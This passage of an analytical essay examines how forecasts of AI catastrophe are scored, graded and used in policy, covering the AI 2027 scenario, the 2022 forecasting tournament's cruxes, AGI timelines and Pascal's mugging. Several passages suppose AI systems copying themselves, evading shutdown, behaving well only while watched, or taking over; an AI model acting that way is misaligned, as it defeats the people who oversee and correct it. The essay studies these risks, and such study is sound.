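| A company lets an AI run a laboratory alone for a month | 80% | 30% | No | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| An AI keeps running for a week after its operators try to stop it | 60% | 10% | No | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Average | | | | 0.34 | 0.09 |

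The sceptic wins easily, but if the company had let the AI run the laboratory, the believer would have won, with a score of 0.14 to the sceptic's 0.22. Because one event can reverse the ranking, three questions are far too few to judge who is the better forecaster.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 50%, and 0.30 by saying 100%. But the score barely distinguishes between forecasts of rare events. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores 0.0001 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.000001, a tiny difference for a tenfold disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithms to compare changes of mind for this reason. They think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

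### AI 2027 and its grades

The AI Futures Project, a small group that includes Lifland and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027 in April 2025. It follows an imaginary company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025, AI agents are impressive but unreliable, and few people use them. Late that year, OpenBrain trains a model that is especially good at helping with AI research. AI begins to automate programming in early 2026, and China brings its AI companies together in one national effort in mid-2026. In 2027, AI takes over programming completely, and superintelligence follows within months. The story has two endings, one in which the AIs kill everybody and one in which their makers slow down and keep control.

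The year in the title was never the whole group's best guess. Astral Codex Ten's announcement, *Introducing AI 2027*, has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Lifland told AXRP that the timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, which means Kokotajlo thought an earlier and a later date about equally likely. Lifland's median for an AI that programs better than any human was 2030.

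Kokotajlo had some claim to attention because much of his 2021 forecast of the next five years of AI came true. Astral Codex Ten lists some errors. Two events happened earlier than he predicted: the United States restricted chip exports in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

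In early 2026 the group graded its own predictions for 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The overall figure was about 0.65. Some of the results were:

| Prediction | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
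| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Lead over its nearest rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The programming test was the clearest miss. The scenario predicted a gain of 13 points from a starting score of 72%, but models gained 2.5. Most of the predictions without numbers were correct, although the group admits that some were easy because they described things that were already true.

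The 0.65 figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged within each category before combining the categories. Averaging the individual predictions gives 0.75, and their median is 0.84. To its credit, the group put the lowest of these in the headline. Progress on METR's time horizons also has two grades, because it was 1.04 times as fast as in the group's model but 0.66 times as fast as on the curve the group originally published, which contained an error.

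The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) graded the scenario again in August 2026 and put the pace at 70 to 90%. The new grade leaves out some old predictions, including the failed one about the programming test, so it doesn't show that AI sped up. The group says its largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, at least according to the survey it had chosen as a measure. The scenario was also wrong about China, which had not merged its AI projects, and about American companies' security, which was worse than in the story.

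The authors did most of this grading themselves, but outsiders have examined it too. The blog Second Thoughts questioned a very poor result for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up the development of AI software. One author replied that the result was poor mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, rather than because progress since then had been so slow. Growth can't be graded well unless the starting point was measured well. METR ran a randomized trial with AI tools from early 2025 and found that they slowed experienced programmers down, while Anthropic's technical staff later reported that AI had roughly doubled their coding speed.

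*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), written by a sceptic, predicts that by the end of 2027 "nothing particularly scary happens" and AI is "still not meaningfully self-improving". The sceptic deserves credit for publishing a forecast, but its wording needs the same repairs as the sample claim. Some people were scared by the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, and the forecast gives no rule for deciding whether those count as "particularly scary".

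### From a grade to a new date

The group uses its grades to revise its forecast dates. In the August update, it expects an "Automated Coder" in mid-2027 if AI keeps advancing at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

The update also gives a simpler method, which extrapolates uplift. Kokotajlo's middle estimates are that AI now doubles programmers' speed, that the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a speed-up of 20. The calculation runs:

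1. The part above 1 has to grow from 2 − 1 = 1 to 20 − 1 = 19.
2. That takes about 4.25 doublings, because 2<sup>4.25</sup> is about 19.
3. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which leads from August 2026 to the spring of 2028.

The result depends heavily on the present speed-up, which nobody knows. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. With that starting value, the part above 1 has to grow 475-fold, and the date moves to the spring of 2030.

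He finds it striking that three different methods gave him nearly the same answer. But the same person chose the inputs for all three, and the group concedes that it may have leaned towards its existing views without noticing. Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically possible. If a government bans large training runs, the forecasts no longer apply, so the outcome can't refute them. Chalmers similarly allows for "defeaters" that would explain why no intelligence explosion happened.

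### From the early steps to the ending

The predictions graded so far are mainly about AI's abilities, money and computing power. If they prove accurate, that is evidence that very capable AI will arrive soon. But it is little evidence about whether that AI will kill anyone, because people who expect AI to stay under control may predict the same test scores and revenues as people who don't. For example, both endings of AI 2027 follow from the same early chapters.

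Even disputes about dates may not show up in test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that a person can expect rapid gains on tests and still expect human-level AI to take a long time, if they think test scores are weak evidence of how close it is. Lifland and Mechanize, the company run by Barnett and his co-authors, differ importantly on this, so both could have predicted 2025's progress perfectly and still disagreed about when human-level AI will arrive.

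The scenario's ending depends mostly on alignment, which has no agreed score. A reader pointed out under the AI Futures Project's grades that until something goes badly wrong, nobody can grade the claim that a model was aligned. A better early test of the ending would be an experiment on what models do when obedience puts them at a disadvantage, with both sides writing down their predictions first.

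### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a forecasting contest with 169 participants, held from June to October 2022. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting world events. The organizers rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments, but the two groups hardly persuaded each other. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and AI experts thought it much more likely.

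By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
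| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so, but the experts did worse on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts also overestimated machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air by more than the superforecasters did. In these cases the experts expected faster change, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, so their AI results don't show that they understand technology better. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

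Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Many of the questions were about rare events or slow trends, which suit such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecast, but not clearly more accurate than assuming the trend would continue.

Forecasters' accuracy from 2022 to 2025 had almost no correlation with how worried they were about long-run risk, so we can't use this record to pick whom to believe about 2100.

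### A search for cruxes

In April and May 2023, the Institute tried to find out why people disagreed so much. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and members of the effective altruism community recommended the worried participants, so they were not a random sample of experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

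The sceptics and the worried group estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population under a million, or its yearly output under $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

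The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would move the two sides towards each other. A good crux has to be uncertain and has to matter. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. These numbers have to fit together, since her present estimate must equal the average of her possible future ones:

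0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

The same rule means that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1% or above.

These are four of the questions, with the median answers. Before considering them, the worried group put the risk at about 25% and the sceptics at about 0.1%.

| By 2030, will ... | Chance: worried group | Chance: sceptics | Risk if yes: worried group | Risk if yes: sceptics |
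|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar body find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown in the wild? | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk? | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 5% or more? | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| the US economy grow by an average of 4% a year or more? | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

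The question about METR was one of the best, yet it would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 for a typical pair. The question about economic growth, though often debated, would change almost nothing. Each side found it most informative to ask whether people like themselves would change their minds. That is sensible if those people would have good reasons, but it gives the other side little evidence.

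These answers can also change a lot with the time spent on them. One question was about the risk after two separate disasters in which AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people. The worried group's median answer was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour, which was lower than their median for the risk before the disasters.

Nearly all the cruxes are not due until 2030, and it is unclear whether any has come true early. The most likely candidate is a question about AI solving new mathematical problems, to which the sceptics gave 20% and the worried group only 10%. AI produced several new results in 2026, but whether they qualify depends on the question's exact wording. The median sceptic said the answer would make no difference. The break-ins of 2026 don't settle the question about METR, which requires a finding that AI can do all three things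 outside a test.

The two sides were closer about the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) emphasizes that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median worried participant 40%, to a group of very bad outcomes over that period, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

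One question, very close to the original sample claim, was when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* objected that this would include a world in which people happily let trustworthy AI advisers decide. The Institute agreed that the question was "highly imperfect". The 405-year gap between the medians therefore measures disagreement about when AI will have that much power, and only indirectly disagreement about how dangerous it will be.

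### How far ahead can anyone see?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped run both projects, has spent decades testing forecasters. His work shows that some people are reliably better than others, but mostly on political questions that are settled within two years. In one large competition, the average question was open for 214 days.

Rosenberg and colleagues cite a rare long-range test that Tetlock and others published in 2023. Experts forecasting 25 years ahead beat a simple extrapolation from past frequencies on at least some kinds of question, but they were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead or less. The study covered "slow-motion variables" in world politics, so it may overstate how well people can predict something that moves as quickly as AI. Nobody knows how accurate forecasts over many decades are.

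This matters when superforecasters reject an argument about 2100. One commenter on the Institute's summary thinks their rejection counts against the argument, because they are careful and have little to gain either way. Another replies that superforecasters earned their reputation on questions settled within months. Their judgment is somewhat useful as a check on weak reasoning, but the 0.12% figure is still not a measurement.

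### The dates on offer in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which its *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey. In April and May 2026, the survey asked about AGI under a demanding definition. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the AI must do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks better than a professional who outperforms 90% of colleagues. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

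The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median years of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Both years assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such an AI exists, which each group considered 80% likely. Someone who gave the experts' median answers would therefore put the chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. That chance would pass 50% only in the late 2050s, because the panel's 75th-percentile year, under the same assumption, is 2065.

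AI companies talk about much earlier dates. OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research acceleration*, says it is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The dates are easier to compare with their definitions beside them:

| Source | What has to exist | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | An AI that its makers value above all their human programmers | Mid-2027 | AI keeps to 75% of the scenario's pace, with no deliberate slowdown |
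| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company's target, not a forecast |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 | Most of the panel agrees that it exists before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 | The same |

None of these dates is for superintelligence, and part of the 23-year spread comes from differing definitions. An AI could replace programmers long before it beat good lawyers and teachers at nearly everything they do on a computer. The rest of the spread is real disagreement, and the forecasts at the slow end also have a questionable record. The panel's median expert expected AI to reach a METR time horizon of 3.4 hours, at an 80% success rate, by the end of 2026. A model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

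Individual forecasters also change their estimates. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Following the same people over time is better than watching a group's median, which can shift just because different people answered. Genewein and colleagues add that when growth may be exponential or faster, small uncertainties become enormous, so a median may be little help to decision-makers.

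### Three forecasts from the sample claim

The last version of the sample claim runs to 2076. If it is right, milder versions of the contest, the unchecked work and the failed shutdown should appear earlier:

1. By the end of 2029, one AI will beat teams of ten leading experts in each of five occupations, which the organizers choose in advance from the published list. It will win at least nine out of ten new tasks in each, with three days for a task against the experts' month.
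2. By the end of 2029, an outside auditor will confirm that people review less than a tenth of the changes that AI makes to the software of at least one leading AI company.
3. By the end of 2029, METR or a similar organization will report that an AI kept running, outside any test, for at least thirty days after its operators first tried to switch it off.

Anyone can score these forecasts in January 2030. The contest would take 5 × 10 × 10 = 500 person-months of expert work, or about 42 person-years, which a government or a large company could afford. If nobody pays for the contest, both sides should treat the forecast that depends on it as void.

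Believers and sceptics may well agree about the audit, since a company could stop reviewing code simply because the code is good. The forecast about switching off an AI divides them most. Suppose a believer gives the sample claim 40% and a sceptic gives it 2%, and they record these numbers for the shutdown forecast:

| | Chance that it comes true | Sample claim if it does | Sample claim if it doesn't |
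|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 25% | 58% | 34% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 20% | 1.8% |

If the forecast fails, the gap between them shrinks from 38 points to about 32. If it comes true, the gap is still 38 points, but the sceptic now thinks the claim is ten times as likely. The sample claim could still come true by 2076 even if all three forecasts fail. Its author should therefore write down now how much three failures would lower their confidence, because in January 2030 it will be tempting to say the forecasts never mattered.

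## Deciding how much weight an untested danger deserves

Governments have to decide what to do about AI long before anyone can settle the sample claim, and doing nothing is one of the options. The usual method is to estimate how likely the danger is and how bad it would be, then compare the result with the cost of preventing it. Some critics think the estimates are too poor to support that comparison.

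### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

An inductive estimate is based on counting similar past events. Insurers can price a driver's risk this way because they have records of many similar drivers. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

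A deductive estimate comes from a reliable model. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they understand the physics well enough to work out how often a large one should happen. Nobody has a comparable model of technology and politics. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the brain, but that comparison has no bearing on whether people would lose control of it.

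That leaves subjective estimates, which are the forecaster's own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call them "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point out that high and low estimates in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of at least 100, even after months of debate.

A forecaster's past success is weak evidence about their estimates of rare dangers, because someone who habitually puts one-in-a-million dangers at 1% could still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never gives less than 1%. To be 95% sure that the exact forecaster scores better, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

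These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a chance below 1%, somewhat more than a thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. But nobody has a thousand settled questions that resemble the loss of human control, so the objection still holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and they then work among others who agree. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to aim high. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others' freedom. In their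 view, a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University, extends the objection to the effects of restricting AI. Nobody can reliably say how much good a restriction would prevent, or even be sure that it would reduce the danger, since it might leave powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and make a single failure more damaging.

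### Refusing to estimate is still a choice

Suppose a $1 billion safety test would prevent $100 billion of damage if a particular disaster happened. The test is worth its price if the probability of the disaster is above 1%. A government that rejects the test as too expensive is acting as if the probability were below 1%, even if no official has estimated it.

Narayanan and Kapoor can't avoid such judgments either. They wrote in a 2024 essay that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented that someone who distrusts all estimates of the risk can't be confident about what would raise it. The appeal to freedom doesn't settle the matter, since people may also reasonably refuse to be exposed to a danger that a company creates.

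Governments rely on judgment in other areas too. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of an analyst who puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%. No two nuclear powers have fought such a war, so the analyst has no past cases to count, but governments still prepare for one. Ministers also go to war or rescue banks on the advice of people who have no reliable model of what will happen. They can ask those advisers for reasons, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a number without reasons deserves very little weight.

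Another comment under the 2024 essay raises a problem that better forecasting would not solve. Choosing a policy requires comparing the risk with it to the risk without it, so anyone who recommends one should give both numbers. For an asteroid, the risk without human action is clear enough. But AI exists only because of human action, and companies try to make it controllable even without a policy requiring it, because customers want products that do as they ask. A statement such as "the risk is 10%" may therefore mean the risk with no further safety work, with the usual amount, or in the world the forecaster actually expects.

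It also helps to first work out how likely the danger must be for a precaution to be worthwhile. Few people can say whether the risk is 3% or 6%, but they may not need to if the precaution is worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%.

### Expected value and Pascal's mugger

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. A ticket with a 10% chance of winning $100 has an expected value of $10. To apply this to catastrophes, we have to put a number on how bad each outcome is, and the method can go badly wrong when that number is enormous and the probability is tiny.

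*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009; the problem's name comes from Yudkowsky) illustrates this with a mugger who has forgotten his gun. He asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him tomorrow with a large profit. Pascal gives him a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping his word, so the mugger offers 2,000 times what the wallet contains. Pascal answers that such a large repayment is much less likely than a small one.

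The mugger then says that he has magic powers. Pascal doubts it, but he admits a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days:

1,000 quadrillion × (1 ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 days

Pascal can find no mistake in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

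His first answer was good, because bigger promises are usually less credible. He abandoned it when he agreed to assign every promise the same probability, which let the mugger promise as much as he liked. It is harder to explain why the probability should always fall at least as fast as the promise grows, and without an explanation a more inventive mugger can try again.

Bradley Monton and some other philosophers propose ignoring any outcome whose probability is small enough. We would then keep the wallet, but *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) lists several bad effects. If we ignore everything below 1 in 10,000, we stop caring whether a danger has a chance of 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 20 million, and whether it would kill one person or a million. What we ignore also depends on how we describe the world. A factory with fifty separate faults, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing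 an explosion, has about a 1 in 400 chance of exploding, but an inspector who considers the faults one at a time would ignore them all.

A more precise rule for ignoring tiny probabilities might avoid this, but Cibinel (2023) argues that every such rule either sometimes lets tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide the choice or produces circular preferences, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

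Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts the conclusion that the others try to avoid. He defines fanaticism as the view that, no matter how good a guaranteed outcome is, a gamble with any chance of success, however small, is better if the prize is large enough. He imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or pay for research that might one day allow minds to live happily forever on computers made of an exotic form of matter. The fanatic would choose the research even if its chance of success were 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>.

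Wilkinson himself finds this counterintuitive, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. He also thinks the alternatives are worse. One way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on how good the world can be. Extra happy lives would then be worth less if many people had already lived happily, so our donor's choice might depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt.

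Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value uncertain outcomes has to accept something unpleasant. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years. That seems a good trade, so he keeps offering new tickets, each for ten times as many years at 99.9% of the previous probability. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years, but your chance of surviving the night is less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup>.

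We can respond to the devil in three ways:

- Be reckless and make all the trades, giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one.
- Be timid and refuse one of the trades, although it offers an enormous gain for a tiny extra risk.
- Say that each ticket is better than the one before but deny that the last is better than the first.

The same problem arises for years of suffering, where Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is, if anything, harder to defend. A timid person might refuse a very small increase in the chance of a bad outcome, even in exchange for making that outcome vastly milder.

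The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) that decision theory is a tool that fails when the values are huge, and that we can stop using it in those cases. This is sensible advice for anyone who meets the mugger, but we still have to decide how large a value must be before the tool fails.

Recklessness would give us little reason to concentrate on AI anyway. Barrett argues in *In Defence of Moderation* that it would have us spend our lives chasing tiny chances of infinite value, because those would outweigh every finite danger. So if someone says we must stop AI even if the chance of disaster is one in a trillion, we can ask why the same reasoning doesn't oblige them to pay the mugger.

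### A danger of several per cent

Most people who worry about AI have much larger probabilities in mind. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty to halt superintelligence, say that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%. Even 5% is 500 trillion times the probability that Pascal gave the mugger. People insure their houses against fires that have far less than a 5% chance in any year, and this isn't considered fanatical. Scher and colleagues add that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less probable and would kill millions of times fewer people.

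Even if a danger has a 5% chance of happening, the chance that a single donation will prevent it could be one in a billion. Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, describes a mugger who uses research on human extinction and humanity's long future to rob a descendant of Pascal. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* replies that work to prevent such dangers is not fundamentally different from voting, since one vote is also very unlikely to decide the result. The comparison is fair for a donor whose contribution adds to those of many others, but less so for one who relies on a speculative chain of events. Tiny probabilities are hardly a problem for a large government, whose laws can change the risk noticeably.

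Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has justified the 5% estimate. Once Pascal named a probability, the mugger could use arithmetic to persuade him to pay, and they have a similar worry about AI. They think experts turn vague fears into exact-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

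However, a very low probability needs justification too. Someone who gives each of the seven premises of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* a probability of only 60%, assuming the earlier ones are true, should still give all seven together about 2.8%. To reach one in a million, they would have to give each premise about 14%. That requires considerable confidence that the premises are wrong, and the evidence on whether training produces the intended aims doesn't justify such confidence in either direction. It is reasonable to treat the danger as more than negligible, but not to treat an estimate of 5% or 10% as a measurement.

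### Cheap and expensive precautions

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and precautions would reduce that to 60. The precautions cost either 1 unit or 30, and we pay for them whether or not the catastrophe happens.

| | Total cost without a catastrophe | Total cost with a catastrophe | Worth paying if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 0 | 100 | |
| Cheap precautions | 1 | 61 | 1 ÷ 40 = 2.5% |
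| Expensive precautions | 30 | 90 | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% |

The thresholds come from expected value. Precautions save 40 units if the catastrophe happens, so they are worth taking when 40 times its probability is more than the number of units they use. Two people who put the probability at 5% and 50% would therefore both accept precautions that use less than 2 units and reject those that use more than 20.

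Dominitz and Manski, the economists who doubted that AI can overcome missing data, describe rules for choosing without probabilities. Their paper, first written in September 2025, applies the rules to surveys and medicine, but they work for any choice. One rule, maximin, is to choose the action with the best worst case. Here it favors even the expensive precautions, because a worst case of 90 is better than one of 100. The statistician Leonard Savage thought this rule too pessimistic and in 1951 suggested minimax regret instead.

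The regret of an action is how much worse it turns out than the best action we could have taken. For the cheap precautions, the calculation runs:

1. If there is no catastrophe, doing nothing would have been best, so buying them has a regret of 1.
2. If there is a catastrophe, buying them would have been best, so doing nothing has a regret of 100 − 61 = 39.
3. The largest possible regret is 1 if we buy them and 39 if we don't, so we should buy them.

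For the expensive precautions, the largest regret is 30 if we buy them and 100 − 90 = 10 if we don't, so we shouldn't buy them. Minimax regret and expected value agree here when the probability is between 2.5% and 75%.

Minimax regret doesn't avoid Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, even though nobody has to supply a probability. In a choice between two actions with two possible outcomes, it always gives the same answer as expected value with a 50% probability for each outcome. With these figures, following it would mean spending up to 20 units on precautions, and a person who thinks the probability is 1% has no reason to agree to that.

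Adding a third action can also change how the rule ranks the other two. With all three available, the largest regret is still 39 for doing nothing and 30 for the expensive precautions. The expensive precautions now rank above doing nothing, although they ranked below it when only those two were compared. The cheap precautions are still best, with a largest regret of 1, but an advocate could make a costly plan look better by changing the list of alternatives.

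Most importantly, someone has to decide which outcomes are possible. If we leave the catastrophe off the list, precautions against it have no value. If we include everything anyone can imagine, then under the rule we should pay Pascal's mugger, since we would regret missing 1,000 quadrillion happy days far more than losing a wallet. Dominitz and Manski warn against both errors. They use "incredible certitude" for a strong belief without a credible basis, and "nihilist" for someone who ignores credible information and treats far too much as possible. They admit that decision theory doesn't determine which possibilities are realistic, so we still have to judge that from the evidence about AI.

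### How bad would it be?

In the table, the catastrophe costs only 100 times as much as the cheap precautions. If it were a hundred times worse, it would cost 10,000 units, and precautions that prevent the same share of the damage would reduce that to 6,000. They would save 4,000 units, so the expensive ones would be worth paying for if the probability of catastrophe were above 30 ÷ 4,000, or 0.75%. Minimax regret would then favor them too, because doing nothing could lead to a regret of 3,970.

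The person who thinks a catastrophe is less likely can therefore be the one who wants to spend more on preventing it. Someone who gives the catastrophe a 40% chance but counts it as 100 should reject the expensive precautions, while someone who gives it a 2% chance but counts it as 10,000 should buy them. Arguing about the probability wouldn't help these two agree, because their policy disagreement comes from how bad they think the catastrophe would be.

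The size of the loss depends largely on who counts. If only people alive today count, extinction means about 8 billion deaths. If people who might live later also count, the loss could be thousands or trillions of times greater, and the probability needed to justify acting falls so low that the problem of Pascal's mugger returns. Evidence about AI can't settle which view is right, because the two views differ over what matters.

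The case for precautions can be made by counting only people alive today, which makes it much stronger than if it depended on future generations. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1% risk of a catastrophe on this scale would have drastic consequences for policy, which is why they care whether the 1% has any basis.

The larger the catastrophe, the more harm a precaution can do if it backfires. Suppose a plan is equally likely to reduce the damage from 100 units to 60 or increase it to 140. The average is still 100, so the plan isn't worth spending anything on, even if we multiply all the damage by a million. Someone who wants an expensive precaution therefore has to show that it would probably help, however bad the catastrophe would be.

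### When waiting is better

In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The figure reflected imprecise measurements, and further measurements settled whether it would hit. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk like this "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that we could find out through research. They put catastrophic misalignment in the same class. They say the risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on events that nobody can observe in advance.

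If research can settle a question, it may be worth waiting for. Suppose a catastrophe costs 1,000 units, or 600 with precautions that cost 30, and has a 10% chance of happening. Suppose also that a study can tell us for certain whether it will happen without a serious delay. The expected costs are:

- Do nothing: 10% × 1,000 = 100
- Take precautions now: 30 + 10% × 600 = 90
- Wait for the study and take precautions only if the danger is real: 10% × (30 + 600) = 63

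Waiting saves 27 units compared with acting now, so the study is worth paying for if it costs less than that. Economists call this saving the value of information.

Waiting no longer saves anything if precautions work much less well after the delay. If late precautions reduce the damage only to 900, the expected loss from waiting is 10% × (30 + 900) = 93, and acting now is better. Acting now is also better if a real danger has more than about a 73% chance of striking before the study ends. An inconclusive study only wastes time, and a study might be inconclusive if a dangerous AI behaved well whenever researchers were watching.

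Scher and colleagues think waiting would fail with AI because nobody could undo the creation of a superintelligence that escaped human control, and because a treaty would become harder to enforce as computer chips spread and training methods improve. Their argument is strong for a model that would be such a superintelligence, but it doesn't show that every new model would be one.

Precautions can be hard to reverse too. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that emergency powers over AI would grow into permanent control over what people may build and publish. Such controls are sometimes lifted, though. In one of their own examples, the US government restricted encryption software and even opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some, but courts and officials eventually removed the restrictions. Governments can repeal a bad law, but it may be impossible to switch off a superintelligence.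 Still, repealing a long ban that had delayed a cure would not help the people who had already died.

### Four responses, from the least demanding to the most

**Measurement and incident reporting** are worth having even if the sample claim is false, because they also reveal ordinary faults and provide the information that makes waiting worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor support reporting requirements and whistleblower protection. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the European duty to report has important limits, and that incidents like the 2026 attack on Hugging Face could go unreported if regulators interpret the duty narrowly. Some incidents have come to light only later, including a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal.

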